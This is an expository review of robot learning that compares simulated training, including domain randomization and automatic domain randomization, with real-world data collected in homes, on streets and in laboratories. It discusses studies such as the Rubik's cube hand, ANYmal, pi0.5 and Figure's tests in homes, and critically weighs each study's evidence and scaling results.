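A camera image is much harder to simulate accurately than eight infrared readings. In *Domain Randomization for Transferring Deep Neural Networks*, Tobin, Fong and colleagues (2017) used domain randomization instead of trying to make their images realistic.

The network had to estimate the coordinates of an object on a table from a single image. For each training image, the simulator put the object in a random place and added up to ten other objects as clutter. It covered every surface, including the robot, with a random colour, gradient or checker pattern. It shifted the camera within a box of 10 × 5 × 10 cm, turned it by up to about 6 degrees, rearranged the lamps and added random noise to the image. Training reduced the distance between the estimate and the true position, which the simulator provided. The researchers then gave the network real photographs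 without further training.

*Unsupervised Feature Learning for Manipulation with Contrastive Domain Randomization* (2021) puts the principle into a formula. Let x stand for what matters, such as the object's position, and e for what doesn't, such as its colour. The simulator turns them into an image o(x, e). If each image has one right answer y, training looks for the network with the lowest average error

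E_e E_x[ℓ(o(x, e), y)]

where ℓ measures the error on one image. Because the simulator chooses e independently of x, the colour gives no information about y, so it can't become a shortcut in the way that the floor did in the example of the cupboards.

The method depends on engineers being right about what is irrelevant. If wet floors are both shiny and slippery, a simulator that varies shine and friction independently will teach a robot to ignore shine, even though it is a useful sign that a floor is slippery.

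Tobin and colleagues' networks located simple shapes in 480 real photographs with an average error of about 1.5 cm, compared with 0.3 to 0.5 cm in simulation. This was accurate enough for a robot to pick up the right object from a cluttered table in 38 of 40 trials.

The researchers also removed one kind of variation at a time from the training images. Without noise, the average error for an object on its own rose from 1.3 cm to 1.4 cm, and without camera movement it rose to 2.0 cm. Leaving out clutter made little difference for an object on its own, but it raised the error on a cluttered real table from 1.8 cm to 7.2 cm. With fewer than 1,000 sets of textures, the network did much worse, even when it trained on 10,000 images. With 1,000 sets, it did about as well after training on 1,000 images as on 10,000.

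In this experiment, variety helped a great deal, but noise hardly helped. The clutter result suggests that variety mainly protects against the kinds of change it includes. The experiment can't show whether the network would still work if the camera were knocked out of position, because the real camera stayed in one place for all 480 photographs.

### Ranges that widen automatically

Tobin and colleagues chose the ranges of variation by hand, which becomes harder as engineers vary more things. A range that is too narrow may not include the real robot, and with one that is too wide, the policy may learn nothing. Akkaya, Andrychowicz and colleagues (2019) automated the choice in *Solving Rubik's Cube with a Robot Hand*, OpenAI's follow-up to its 2018 robot hand experiment. Ordinary software worked out which faces of the cube to turn, so the policy only had to learn to turn and flip the cube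 without dropping it.

Their method, automatic domain randomization, starts with a single simulated world based on measurements of the real hand. Each quantity that can vary, such as friction, has a range that starts as a single value. The program repeatedly picks one quantity, sets it to one end of its range, draws the others at random from their ranges and runs the policy. Once it has enough results for that end, it averages them. If the average is above an upper threshold, the program widens the range slightly at that end, and if it is below a lower threshold, the program narrows it. By the end of training, gravity ranged from 6 to 14 m/s² and the weight of the Rubik's cube from 36 to 158 grams.

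The researchers measured the total variety as the average logarithm of the widths of the d ranges:

H = (1/d) Σ log(φ_i^H − φ_i^L)

An increase of 0.69 in H means that the ranges are typically twice as wide.

They compared automatic and hand-chosen ranges on an easier task, in which the hand turns a block to one requested position after another, up to 50 in a row. After the same amount of training, the two policies did about equally well in simulation, averaging 42.5 with hand-chosen ranges and 40.5 with automatic ones. Over ten trials each on the real hand, the policy trained with hand-chosen ranges averaged 2.7 and the one trained with automatic ranges averaged 13.3. The automatic ranges were typically at least 1.6 times as wide. A policy trained for longer and on more computers, with even wider ranges, averaged 32 on the real hand.

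Because the training was also longer, it is impossible to say how much of that last gain came from variety. In simulation, policies trained on wide ranges of variation from the start learned more slowly than one whose ranges widened as it improved.

Policies trained on narrow ranges could also perform worse after the equipment changed. OpenAI's earlier policy for the block averaged 18.8 successes in the original study, but only 4 when the researchers reran it after modifying the hand and its surroundings.

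The network that located the Rubik's cube in camera images shows even more clearly that picking the network that is more accurate in simulation can be a mistake. Trained without randomization, it misjudged the cube's orientation by 4 degrees in simulation but by 129 degrees on real images. Trained with randomization, it was off by 6.5 degrees in simulation and 7.8 degrees on real images.

The best policy completed a full 43-move sequence on the real Rubik's cube in two of ten trials, and at least half of it in six. The sequence was about as long as any the hand would need. These trials used a cube with built-in sensors that reported the angles of its faces. With cameras alone, the policy never completed the sequence.

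The researchers also put a rubber glove on the hand, tied some of its fingers together, covered it with a blanket, and prodded the cube with a pen and a toy giraffe. The policy hadn't trained under any of these conditions, yet it managed several turns and flips in each. The researchers didn't count successes and failures, so the tests show that the policy could handle such changes but not how reliably.

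Memory seems to be part of the explanation. In simulation, the first flip of the cube took about 1.6 seconds longer than later flips, which took about 4 seconds each. When the researchers erased the policy's memory in the middle of a trial, it slowed down and then sped up again. They could also predict from the memory, with more than 80% accuracy, whether the cube was larger or smaller than average. The policy was apparently inferring properties of the cube it was holding, so it could handle different cubes differently. It could also partly adjust to a broken joint. Failures jumped when a simulated joint stopped moving, then became rarer, though the hand never did as well as an intact one.

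### Walking on ground that was never simulated

In *Learning Quadrupedal Locomotion over Challenging Terrain*, Lee, Hwangbo and colleagues (2020) at ETH Zurich trained a four-legged robot called ANYmal in a simulator where the ground was always rigid and came in only a few types of shape, such as hills and steps. The robot could not see and sensed only the positions of its joints and the movement of its body.

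A policy with so little information learned almost nothing by trial and error alone, so the researchers trained a teacher first. The teacher received data on the exact shape of the ground and which feet were touching it. It then guided a student policy that received only recent readings from the robot's own sensors. Throughout training, the program generated terrain that was difficult but not impossible for the current policy.

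The student then walked on mud, moss, snow, rubble and thick vegetation and through running water, without any adjustment between places. In mud, it averaged 0.34 metres per second, compared with 0.20 for a conventional controller designed by engineers. The conventional controller often fell, and its average excludes those falls. ANYmal could still climb steps of up to 13.4 cm while carrying a 10 kg load, nearly a quarter of its weight, though the simulator had never included such a load. In a robotics competition run by DARPA, the American defence research agency, the student controlled two robots through four one-hour missions without a failure.

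Training on rigid ground may have been enough because ANYmal was blind. Mud, a loose board and a branch look different, but ANYmal senses each only as a foot that sinks, slides or stops too early. Feet also slip and catch on rigid steps in a simulator. The distance d between simulation and forest in Ben-David and colleagues' bound may therefore be small for a robot that senses only its own legs, though it would be large for one that relied on a camera. Trial and error in the simulator also gave the teacher plenty of experience of its own mistakes.

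The policy uses the history of the robot's movements to respond to ground the robot can't see. Rapid Motor Adaptation, a later method, uses a separate network to estimate such conditions from the same kind of history.

These trials are strong evidence that a robot can handle natural terrain without training on it. They don't show that simulation is better than physical experience, because they compared the simulation-trained policy with a hand-designed controller, not with a policy trained outdoors.

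In theory, a blind robot should be cautious even on easy ground, because it can't tell that the ground is easy. In 2022, the ETH group added a map of the ground ahead, built from the robot's sensors. *Recent Approaches for Perceptive Legged Locomotion* (2022) reports that the new policy was faster than the blind one even on flat ground, because the robot could detect that the ground was flat.

The map was often wrong. Snow and glass caused sensor errors, and tall grass could look like solid ground. Part of the network therefore weighed the map against measurements from the legs. For example, when the robot stepped onto a block of foam, the network at first placed the ground at the block's top surface. It corrected the estimate once a leg sank through the foam, and it kept the correction.

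In *Learning robust perceptive locomotion for quadrupedal robots in the wild* (2022), ANYmal used this system to hike a 2.2 km mountain loop in Switzerland, over wet rock and tree roots. It finished in 78 minutes, two more than a hiking planner suggested, without falling. It stopped only to get new batteries and have a detached shoe put back on. One hike can't establish a failure rate, but it included thousands of steps on ground nobody had prepared.

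Engineers have since used the same approach for humanoids. *Introducing Helix 02* describes the control system of a humanoid built by the American company Figure. Figure says it trained the system's lowest layer, which handles balance and coordination, entirely in simulation, in more than 200,000 randomized worlds running in parallel. In a company video, the robot walks around a kitchen for four minutes, emptying and loading a dishwasher without help.

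Figure doesn't report the number of attempts or the failure rate, so the video is weaker evidence than the ANYmal trials. The training also used real-world data, since the lowest layer learned to imitate more than 1,000 hours of recorded human movement. Figure makes its claim about simulation only for this layer, not for the network above it, which uses the cameras and controls the hands.

Researchers are still asking whether one policy should handle every kind of ground. *Learning Terrain-Specialized Policies for Adaptive Locomotion in Challenging Environments* (2025) compares a single general policy with a set of specialized policies that a program switches between. It uses a newer ANYmal but trains and tests only in simulation, so its results don't show how either design would perform on a real hillside.

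### The indoor-training effect

Jakobi and colleagues got the best results from a simulator as noisy as reality. In *The Indoor-Training Effect*, Bono, Madan and colleagues (2024) report cases where training without the noise worked better. They named the effect after tennis, where a beginner may learn the strokes faster indoors than in the wind.

They built 60 small game worlds, of which 33 were versions of Pac-Man, 18 of Pong and 9 of Breakout. In Pac-Man, the player eats pellets in a maze and avoids ghosts. In Pong and Breakout, it hits a ball with a paddle. The worlds were small enough for the researchers to list every possible state and the probability of moving from one to another. To add noise, they changed each probability p of moving from state s to state s′ after action a into

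T_δ(s, a, s′) = (|S|p + δ) / (|S| + Σδ)

where |S| is the number of states, δ is a random number centred on zero, and the sum over all possible next states keeps the total probability at 1. In a game with 1,000 states, a δ of 0.1 gives a previously impossible move a probability of about 1 in 10,000. Since almost a thousand such moves may be possible at every step, a ghost will occasionally jump across the maze.

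For each noisy world, the researchers compared agents trained in that world with agents trained in the same game without noise. They tested both kinds in the noisy world. Each agent trained for 1,000 games, and the results are averages over 500 agents of each kind.

On many of the Pac-Man boards, agents trained without noise scored higher than those trained with it, at both low and high noise. In Pong and Breakout, they did as well as the others or better. The effect also appeared when the researchers changed the rules instead of adding noise. Agents that had practised against randomly moving ghosts did better against teleporting ghosts than agents that had practised against teleporting ones. In Pong, practising against a paddle that moved differently from the one in the test also helped, but less.

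The effect wasn't universal, and the researchers looked for an explanation in what the agents had tried during training. They measured the share of state-action pairs that only one kind of agent, trained either with or without noise, had explored. This share was larger on average where the agents trained with noise did better. Where both kinds had explored much the same pairs, the agents trained without noise did as well or better.

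MIT's *New training approach could help AI agents perform better in uncertain conditions* (2025) reports the researchers' interpretation that, if both agents practise the same situations, the one trained without noise may find the rules easier to learn. They also suggest that if the noisy world requires something that never comes up in the noise-free one, the agent trained without noise will not have practised it, like a player who has only practised forehands and then needs a backhand.

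To support this explanation, Bono and colleagues report correlations of 0.43 in Pac-Man and 0.26 in Pong between the difference in exploration and the advantage of training without noise. As they define these quantities, a positive correlation would mean that the advantage grows as exploration differs more, the opposite of what they conclude. The comparison of averages supports their conclusion, so the sign may be an error, but the correlations can't count as further evidence until someone resolves the discrepancy. The researchers also didn't control exploration directly, so it may accompany the effect without causing it.

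### From small games to robots

Most of these agents learned with a table that holds one number, Q(s, a), for each action in each state. The number estimates the total future reward. In the most familiar version, called Q-learning, the agent updates it after every move:

Q(s, a) ← Q(s, a) + α[r + γ max Q(s′, a′) − Q(s, a)]

Here r is the reward just received, γ reduces the weight of later rewards, and α sets how much each new experience changes the estimate. Bono and colleagues used α = 0.05.

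This rule suggests one way noise could do harm. If the outcomes of an action vary randomly with standard deviation σ and α is fixed at 0.05, the estimate keeps fluctuating with a standard deviation of about 0.16σ, however long the agent trains. More noise means larger fluctuations, so the agent more often prefers a worse action. The researchers didn't test this explanation. If it is right, the effect comes partly from the learning method. With enough exploration and a gradually shrinking α, Q-learning finds the best policy for the world it practises in, so an agent trained in the noisy world would then do at least as well there as any other.

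A table is also very different from a robot's policy. It treats every state separately, so it can't learn a shortcut such as the colour of the floor, and it can't apply what it has learned to a state it has never visited. A robot with a camera almost never sees exactly the same image twice. The researchers found similar results in Pac-Man with a neural network instead of a table, which makes the effect more credible, but they acknowledge that they tested only games. Their suggestion that robots might learn basic skills in simple, controlled settings is still a hypothesis.

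Even so, the game results contradict the rule that practice should always be as noisy as the test, though they are easier to reconcile with the Khepera result than they first appear. In theory, noise in demonstrations helps by taking the learner into states it would otherwise miss, but the game agents tried random actions during training, so they often reached such states without noise in the world. The Khepera's network made exact right-angled turns in simulation, so it never practised recovering from a slightly wrong turn, and it failed when the real robot made one. Noise is therefore useful when it gives the learner practice it would not otherwise get, but it may hinder learning when it only makes the results of that practice harder to interpret.

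For physical robots, the evidence is stronger for variety. The robot hand and ANYmal both coped with conditions that were missing from their simulators, so a policy can become robust to at least some changes without physical training. But real-world experience had shaped the simulators. *Understanding Domain Randomization for Sim-to-real Transfer* (2021) explains that engineers usually calibrate a simulator against the physical system before they randomize it, so that the random versions will cover the real one. OpenAI's researchers did this for the hand and found that modelling its tendons and joints more accurately improved the results significantly. They calibrated the simulated Rubik's cube only roughly and relied on wide randomization ranges to make up for the inaccuracy.

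Such measurements take much less work than thousands of hours of robot practice, but engineers have to know what to measure. That is easier for a leg that pushes against the ground than for a hand that has to fold a towel. None of these experiments compared simulated training with the same amount of physical training on the same task.

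## Physical robots trained in homes and other unarranged places

Laboratory robots practise on real objects with real cameras, but Gupta, Murali and colleagues (2018) argued in *Robot Learning in Homes* that this is not enough, because few homes have the white tablecloths and green backgrounds common in laboratories. They trained a robot to grasp objects in people's homes and compared it with models trained elsewhere, using homes the robot had never visited.

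An industrial arm costs more than $20,000, so researchers built a robot for less than $3,000 from a small arm, a wheeled base, a camera and a laptop. They scattered objects around six homes and let several of these robots drive about at random and try to pick things up. Each robot located an object in its camera image, lowered its gripper straight down and recorded whether the grasp had worked. The researchers used the robots' roughly 28,000 attempts to train a network to predict whether a grasp at the centre of a small patch of the image would succeed, and at what angle.

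The researchers tested the models in three other homes found on Airbnb. In each home, the robot tried to pick up 20 new objects in four orientations, for a total of 240 attempts per model. One comparison model was trained on grasps from a laboratory. The other, DexNet, was a leading system for picking objects out of bins.

| Test home | Trained in homes | Trained in a laboratory | DexNet |
|---|---|---|---|
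| 1 | 58.8% | 31.3% | 38.8% |
| 2 | 57.5% | 11.3% | 26.3% |
| 3 | 70.0% | 12.5% | 21.3% |
| All three | 62.1% | 18.3% | 28.8% |

The gap is far too large to be chance, but training in homes is not the only possible reason for it. DexNet needs accurate depth images, and the robot's cheap camera produced poor ones in sunlit rooms. The laboratory data came from a Baxter, a much more accurate robot with a different arm, so the model trained on that data was tested on a new robot as well as in new surroundings.

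The change of robot may have mattered a great deal. When Gupta and colleagues tested the same laboratory-trained model in a laboratory on a Sawyer, another industrial arm, it picked up an object in only 1 of 80 attempts, a failure that unfamiliar homes can't explain. The home-trained model hadn't been trained on the Sawyer either, but it succeeded in 62 of 80 attempts.

A cleaner comparison used the same cheap robots in homes and in a laboratory. The researchers trained a second model on grasps that some of these robots had collected in a single laboratory environment, then tested how well both models predicted the outcomes of recorded grasps that neither had trained on. For grasps recorded in homes, the home-trained model was right 73.0% of the time and the laboratory-trained model 56.1%. For grasps recorded in the laboratory, their accuracy was nearly equal, at 71.1% and 71.2%. Training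 in homes therefore made predictions more accurate in homes without making them noticeably less accurate in the laboratory.

This is good evidence that exposure to homes helps overall, but it doesn't show how much of the benefit came from the variety of the data and how much from its resemblance to real homes. The home data came from six homes and the laboratory data from one environment, so data from six differently furnished laboratories might have worked as well. The study also doesn't report the size of the laboratory set or where the recorded home grasps came from. If those grasps came from the six training homes, the home-trained model had an extra advantage.

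### Noise that had to be removed

The cheap robots had weak motors and imperfect calibration, so they often closed the gripper slightly to one side of where they had aimed. The recording then linked the success or failure to the wrong spot. This noise made the labels wrong, unlike the deliberate jolts in DART.

Gupta and colleagues added a second network to estimate where the gripper had really closed. Let I be the patch the robot aimed at, and let Î be any of nine candidates, namely that patch and eight around it. The probability of a successful grasp g at angle θ is then

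P(g | I, θ, R) = Σ P(g | Î, θ) × P(Î | R)

where the sum runs over the nine candidates and R stands for what is known about the robot and the scene. The first factor is the chance that a grasp at Î would work. The second is the chance that the gripper really closed there. Suppose a robot aims at the rim of a mug, where a grasp works 90% of the time, but has a 30% chance of landing on a spot where it works only 20% of the time. Its chance of success is 0.7 × 0.9 + 0.3 × 0.2, or 69%. A failed attempt is then weaker evidence that the rim is a bad place to grasp, because the gripper may have missed it.

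The two networks learned together from the successes and failures, so nobody had to record the true positions. The second network received each robot's identification number because every robot had its own pattern of errors.

On the Sawyer, the home-trained model with this correction succeeded in 62 of 80 attempts, compared with 45 for the model without it. The paper's abstract reports a gain of about 10%, but the gain was 21 percentage points in this test and 3 points in predicting home grasps. By either measure, the robots learned more from the home data once the researchers had modelled this kind of noise.

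### How many places, and how many recordings

Going from one environment to six is too large a jump to show how success depends on the number of environments. Lin, Hu and colleagues (2025) varied that number systematically in *Data Scaling Laws in Imitation Learning for Robotic Manipulation*. They collected more than 40,000 demonstrations with hand-held grippers and ran more than 15,000 trials on physical robots.

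Most of the work concerned two tasks. In one, the robot poured water from a bottle into a mug and put the bottle on a coaster. In the other, it placed a computer mouse on a mouse pad, facing forward. For each task, the researchers collected data on 32 objects in one environment, on one object in 32 environments, and on 32 objects, each in a different environment. They recorded 120 demonstrations for each combination of object and environment.

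They then trained policies on 1, 2, 4, 8, 16 or all 32 of these, with varying shares of the demonstrations, and tested the policies on new objects, in new environments or both. Testers gave each step of the task up to three points, and the score S is the share of possible points that a policy earned. To limit bias, the researchers ran competing policies in random order from identical starting positions.

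The shortfall from a perfect score followed a power law:

1 − S = βN^(−α)

Here N is the number of training objects, environments or pairs, and β and α are constants fitted to the results. Each doubling of N multiplies the shortfall by 2^(−α), so it shrinks faster when α is larger.

| What varied in training | α, pouring water | α, placing the mouse | Reduction in the shortfall per doubling |
|---|---|---|---|
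| Objects | 0.703 | 0.697 | 39% and 38% |
| Environments | 0.844 | 0.466 | 44% and 28% |
| Both together | 0.579 | 0.683 | 33% and 38% |

For placing the mouse with both varied, β was 1.263. With 32 pairs, the predicted shortfall is 1.263 × 32^(−0.683), or about 0.12, which corresponds to a score of 0.88. With 64 pairs, the predicted score is about 0.93. To reach 0.99, the number of pairs would have to be

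N = (1.263 / 0.01)^(1 / 0.683) ≈ 1,190

For putting a mouse on a pad, Lin and colleagues predicted 1,191 pairs and left the prediction for others to test. At 50 demonstrations per pair, that would be about 60,000 demonstrations.

The prediction is uncertain because each curve is fitted to only six points. For a single pair, the formula gives a shortfall of 1.26, although the largest possible shortfall is 1. It also overestimates the shortfall for 32 pairs. In the final tests, a policy trained on that many scored 0.933, a shortfall of 0.067. Starting from that result and keeping the same α, about 520 pairs would be enough for 0.99. But some errors may remain however many environments the data cover, in which case the policy might never reach 0.99. Lin and colleagues recognized this possibility but had too few points to estimate how much error would remain.

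The evidence on the number of demonstrations is firmer. With 8, 16 and 32 pairs, scores stopped improving at about 400, 800 and 1,600 demonstrations respectively, or about 50 per pair. More environments also helped when the total number of demonstrations stayed the same, as expected if variety itself matters. The shortcut calculation predicts both results.

Using more varied objects could partly make up for a lack of environments. When all the pouring data came from one environment, training on four objects instead of one raised the score from 0.14 to 0.36. With 16 environments, training on four objects in each scored 0.73, no better than the 0.74 for one object in each. Even with one object per environment, the data already included 16 different objects.

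Lin and colleagues concluded that 32 environments, each with its own object and 50 demonstrations, were enough for tasks of this difficulty. They tested this on two new tasks, folding a towel and unplugging a charger. Four people collected all the data for both in one afternoon. In eight new environments, the robot folded the towel in 35 of 40 trials and unplugged the charger in 36 of 40. In the two earlier tasks, it poured the water in 34 of 40 trials and placed the mouse in 37 of 40.

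These tasks are short, and each policy could do only one. The towel, for example, needed a single fold from left to right. Still, the robot reached these success rates without any data from the test environments or recordings of its own mistakes.

### Sidewalks in 35 countries

A robot navigating a street makes a long series of decisions, so its errors have more time to compound than those of an arm placing a mouse on a pad. Suomela, Takahata and colleagues (2026), in *Data Scaling for Navigation in Unknown Environments*, tested whether variety matters as much for navigation. Their data came from an online game in which members of the public remotely steer small sidewalk robots. After cleaning, the dataset held 4,565 hours of driving from 161 locations in 35 countries.

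The policy received the current camera image and the distance and direction to a goal, but no map. The researchers left out all data from within 95 km of the test sites, which were in China, Kenya, Mauritius and Botswana. The test routes had 30 segments, each 30 to 90 metres long, and every policy attempted each segment three times. A segment counted as a failure if the robot got stuck after a collision, left the route for good or needed a person to prevent harm. The experiments covered 125 km of autonomous driving.

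Suomela and colleagues trained 21 policies, varying the number of locations and the hours of data from each, to separate the effects of quantity and variety. Additional hours from the same locations made almost no difference, and about two hours per location seemed to be enough. Additional locations reduced failures even when the total stayed at 128 hours. The failure rate was roughly proportional to N^(−0.229), where N is the number of locations, so doubling the number of locations reduced failures by about 15%.

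That is a slow improvement. Engineers would need about 21 times as many locations to halve the failures, whereas the curve for placing the mouse implies that 2.8 times as many pairs would halve the shortfall. The two figures aren't strictly comparable, because Lin and colleagues awarded partial credit and Suomela and colleagues counted whole segments. But they do show that some tasks need a much larger increase in places than others for a similar improvement. The sidewalk results showed no sign of levelling off at 64 locations, so the cost of collecting data may be what limits further progress there.

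The choice of locations also mattered. Policies trained on one set of eight locations got stuck spinning in circles at the Kenyan site and did worse overall than the trend predicted. The problem disappeared when the researchers added more locations. They suspect that data quality differed between places, which would make the number of locations only a rough measure of useful variety.

The players' data were also noisy because the compasses were unreliable and the drivers varied in skill. In a separate comparison of learning methods, the simplest ones, which predict a single best action, did better than methods that can represent several alternative actions. Suomela and colleagues suggest that the more flexible methods had learned to reproduce some of the noise. The differences were small, but like the mislabelled grasps, they suggest that noise in real-world data can hurt learning.

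### More homes for one robot

Household chores combine the difficulties of moving around a room and handling objects in it. In 2025, Physical Intelligence released π0.5, a vision-language-action model for robots with two arms on a wheeled base. Given an instruction such as "clean the bedroom", the model first generates a smaller step as text, such as "pick up the pillow", and then the movements to carry it out.

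Black, Brown and colleagues (2025) trained versions of their model *π0.5* on data from 3, 12, 22, 53, 82 and 104 locations. Each version trained on the same number of distinct samples, so the versions with more locations had less data from each. They tested the versions on putting dishes in a sink, putting an item in a drawer, putting laundry in a basket and making a bed. Average performance generally rose with the number of locations, as did the robot's ability to pick out the object it had been told to move, including kinds of object that were missing from the robot data.

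The experiment may understate the value of variety. All versions had first trained on data from other robots, which probably included fixed arms in many homes, so even the version with three locations had some indirect experience of other kitchens.

These comparisons took place in mock kitchens and bedrooms, which are easier to reset between trials than real homes. Black and colleagues then ran the finished model in three real homes outside its training data, with ten trials per task. It did about as well there as in the mock rooms. It still had trouble with unfamiliar drawer handles, and it sometimes opened and closed a drawer several times while putting things away. The robot's arm could also block its view of the spill it was supposed to wipe.

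### Training in the place of use

If real-world data is valuable because it is faithful, the best data should come from the home or street where the robot will work. Two of these studies included policies trained on such data.

Black and colleagues trained a version of π0.5 on data from the test rooms and from other robots. It performed about as well as the version trained on data from 104 other locations. For these tasks, then, data from enough different places could replace data from the place where the robot is used.

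Suomela and colleagues compared three kinds of policy on their sidewalk routes. The first trained on 3,600 hours of data from 153 other locations, the second on that data plus 25 hours from each test site, and the third on only 25 hours from its own test site.

| Training data | Interventions per 100 m | Distance before the first failure |
|---|---|---|
| Other locations | 0.86 | 64 m |
| Other locations and the test sites | 0.67 | 123 m |
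| Test site only | 1.86 | 39 m |

The policies trained only on local data did worst, although at three of the four sites that data included the test route. They tended to repeat the route they had learned regardless of the goal. At the Chinese site, where the robot passes the same central spot several times on the way to different goals, the policy often set off in the wrong direction because it relied on the view of the place rather than the goal.

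One of the four local policies may exaggerate the average. At the site in Botswana, it only drove straight ahead and never succeeded, and the researchers couldn't determine why.

Adding local data to the large-scale data still helped. The policy trained on both went almost twice as far before its first failure as the one trained only on large-scale data, which matters considerably to someone who has to walk out and rescue the robot. Suomela and colleagues emphasize that the two policies had similar success rates, and they suggest that enough variety can largely remove the need for local demonstrations. It seems sensible to collect varied data first, and then a few hours of data from the place of use if failures cause serious problems.

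### What the homes did not supply

The policies in these studies benefited considerably from data that didn't come from homes or streets. In the first stage of π0.5's training, 97.6% of the examples came from sources other than wheeled robots doing household tasks, including laboratory recordings, other types of robot, and captioned images from the web. Performance was significantly worse when Black and colleagues skipped this stage and trained directly on data from the 104 locations, and also when they trained only on data from the test rooms.

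Physical Intelligence's model announcement, *π0.5* (2025), reports results for versions each trained without one source of data. In this test, the robot had to move a named object into a drawer or sink. The unfamiliar objects were of kinds absent from the robot data, such as a funnel and a pill bottle.

| Training data | Success with familiar kinds of object | Success with unfamiliar kinds |
|---|---|---|
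| Everything | 83% | 94% |
| Without web data | 82% | 74% |
| Without laboratory data from other robots | 67% | 49% |
| Without data from fixed arms in many homes | 57% | 31% |

The two columns come from somewhat different tests, which is why the complete model could do better with unfamiliar objects than with familiar ones. Within each column, performance fell most when the home data were removed, even though those data came from a different kind of robot. It also fell sharply without the laboratory data, so staged data were evidently a useful supplement, like the simulated data in Wei and colleagues' trials. The table can't show which source is more useful per hour of data, because the sources probably differed in size.

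Lin and colleagues found an even stronger dependence on earlier training. Their pouring policy scored 0.90 when the network that interpreted its camera images had already learned from a large collection of ordinary pictures. The score fell to 0.03 when that network started from random values, even with the same 32 training environments. The policy failed completely when the researchers used the picture-trained network without adjusting it to the robot's data. Thirty-two environments were enough to teach the robot to pour water in a new room only because the network had already learned to interpret images.

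The studies also filtered their real-world data. Suomela and colleagues began with about 8,000 hours of driving and removed over 40%, including stretches where the robot stood still or a sensor reading was missing. In the final stage of π0.5's training, Black and colleagues kept only successful episodes below a certain length, which excluded many of the failures that the robots' operators had recorded. The results show that heavily filtered real-world data can still produce policies that work in new places, but neither group reports how the policies would have performed without the filtering, so we can't tell whether it helped.

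### Thirty unfamiliar homes

In September 2026, Figure tested a different kind of initial training. Its new model, Helix 2.5, first learned from Index, the company's collection of videos of people doing everyday activities. Participants record the videos with a smartphone app or a wearable camera. Figure then trained the model on robot data for three household tasks. Its chief executive, Brett Adcock (2026), announced that the company had rented 30 homes in the San Francisco Bay Area to test the model.

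Infobae's *Crean un robot humanoide que dobla perfecto toallas, hace la cama* (2026) describes the rules for testing a humanoid robot on household tasks. To tidy a living room, the robot had to put 13 to 15 scattered toys in a basket, with at most a minute for each toy. To fold a towel, it had three minutes to bring the four corners within an inch of one another. To make a bed, it had to move the pillows and both corners of the duvet to the top third of the bed and leave the cover smooth. A trial counted as a failure if the robot only partly succeeded or if a person had to step in for safety.

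Figure collected no training data in the 30 homes and, for each task, used the same version of the model in all of them. It had set aside the test toys, towels and bedding and checked that they didn't appear in the data for the three tasks. This was a zero-shot test of homes and objects but not of tasks, because the robots had trained for these tasks elsewhere, as Market Business News' *Physical AI takes robots into factory pilots and home trials* points out. The test was still harder than Figure's previous ones. According to Infobae, the earlier Helix 02 relied on data from the same places where it would later work, so the video of a robot unloading a dishwasher with it was not evidence of how it would perform in unfamiliar kitchens.

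Леви's column in the Russian newspaper Kommersant, *Подход Figure строится на предварительном обучении*, reports 237 complete successes in 420 trials, or 56%. A second model with the same design and task data, but no training on Index, succeeded in 8.3% of trials according to Kommersant and 9% according to Infobae. The evaluations were blind, and with so many trials chance can't explain the difference.

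These are the company's own figures, and Gulf News' *Robot walks into 30 stranger homes* notes that no independent experts have reviewed them. If accurate, they show that videos of people can greatly improve a robot's performance in new homes. That would be important because such videos are much cheaper than robot data. At the reported rate, Index grows by about 35 minutes of video every second.

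But the comparison model started from random values, with no earlier training, as did the network that scored 0.03 in Lin and colleagues' pouring task. A very low success rate is expected from such a model. Most developers would have begun with a model trained on internet data, as Figure itself did for Helix 02, and the experiment doesn't show how much better Index is than that usual starting point. It also doesn't show that videos from people's homes are better than staged ones, since neither model was trained on the same amount of video from a set built for recording. The result supports the claim that exposure is better than no exposure, which is weaker than the claim Gupta and colleagues tested with their cheap robots in homes and in the laboratory.

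The strict scoring also makes 56% hard to compare with results from other studies. Black and colleagues gave points for each part of a task, so a robot that put two of four dishes in the sink scored about 50%. Suppose a robot tidying 14 toys succeeds with each one independently of the others. To clear the whole room 56% of the time, it must succeed with each toy about 96% of the time, because 0.96^14 is about 0.56. The same robot would score about 96% if it were graded by the toy, but it would still leave at least one toy on the floor in 44% of attempts. Figure cautions that general humanoid robotics is not a solved problem.

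## Which property of real-world data does the work

Figure's test in 30 homes could not show which feature of the videos of people helped. A more precise experiment would keep the physical robot and the tests the same and change one feature of the training data. Several groups came close to this design in 2026, mostly by comparing a small set of real demonstrations with simulated ones.

### A few real demonstrations against many simulated ones

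Fang, Liang and colleagues (2026), in *Sim-and-Human Co-training for Data-Efficient and Scene-Generalizable Bimanual Manipulation*, taught a two-armed robot to stack bowls, ring a service bell, put bread in a cabinet and lift a long roller. They recorded 80 real demonstrations of each task in four tabletop scenes. Before using these, they trained some policies on 500 simulated demonstrations per task, 500 recordings of people doing the task by hand, or both. They then tested the robot in the same four scenes and in two new ones with unfamiliar tablecloths, clutter, objects and lighting.

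| Training before the 80 real demonstrations | Familiar scenes (160 trials) | New scenes (80 trials) |
|---|---|---|
| None | 40.0% | 8.8% |
| Recordings of people | 42.5% | 22.5% |
| Simulation | 47.5% | 27.5% |
| Both | 67.5% | 62.5% |

The gap of 53.7 points in the new scenes is far too large to be due to chance, although each result comes from a single trained policy per task. The best policies had trained on 1,080 demonstrations per task, while the worst had trained on 80 and had no earlier robot training. π0.5, which had extensive earlier robot training, succeeded in 55% of 20 trials in new scenes after training on the 80 bowl-stacking demonstrations. The policy without earlier robot training succeeded in 15%, and the one with both extra sources in 75%. Part of the 53.7-point gap therefore comes from the worst policies' lack of earlier robot training.

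Fang and colleagues also compared policies for the bowl task whose training data each took a person eight hours to collect. The policy trained on 80 real demonstrations plus simulation and recordings of people scored 45 points higher than one trained on 160 real demonstrations. Each added source made little difference on its own. Adding simulation to the 160 real demonstrations gained 10 points, or two of 20 trials, and replacing half of the demonstrations with recordings of people lost 5 points, or one trial. The researchers did not count simulation time, since it needs no operator. The real demonstrations came from very few scenes, and Lin and colleagues' results suggest that spending the same hours in many different rooms would have produced a better policy from real demonstrations alone.

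In *Reinforcement Learning-Based Sim-Real Co-Training for VLA Models*, Shi, Chen and colleagues (2026) used even less real data, 20 to 50 demonstrations per task. Their robot arm had to put an object in a bowl, push a cube of a named colour, open a drawer and close one. They tested π0.5 and OpenVLA, an older open-source vision-language-action model, with 164 trials for each model and training method. With real demonstrations alone, average success across the four tasks was 26.7% for π0.5 and 9.1% for OpenVLA. Co-training, in which one policy learns from real and simulated demonstrations together, raised this to 45.9% and 40.0%. Adding reinforcement learning in the simulator raised it to 66.1% and 64.0%.

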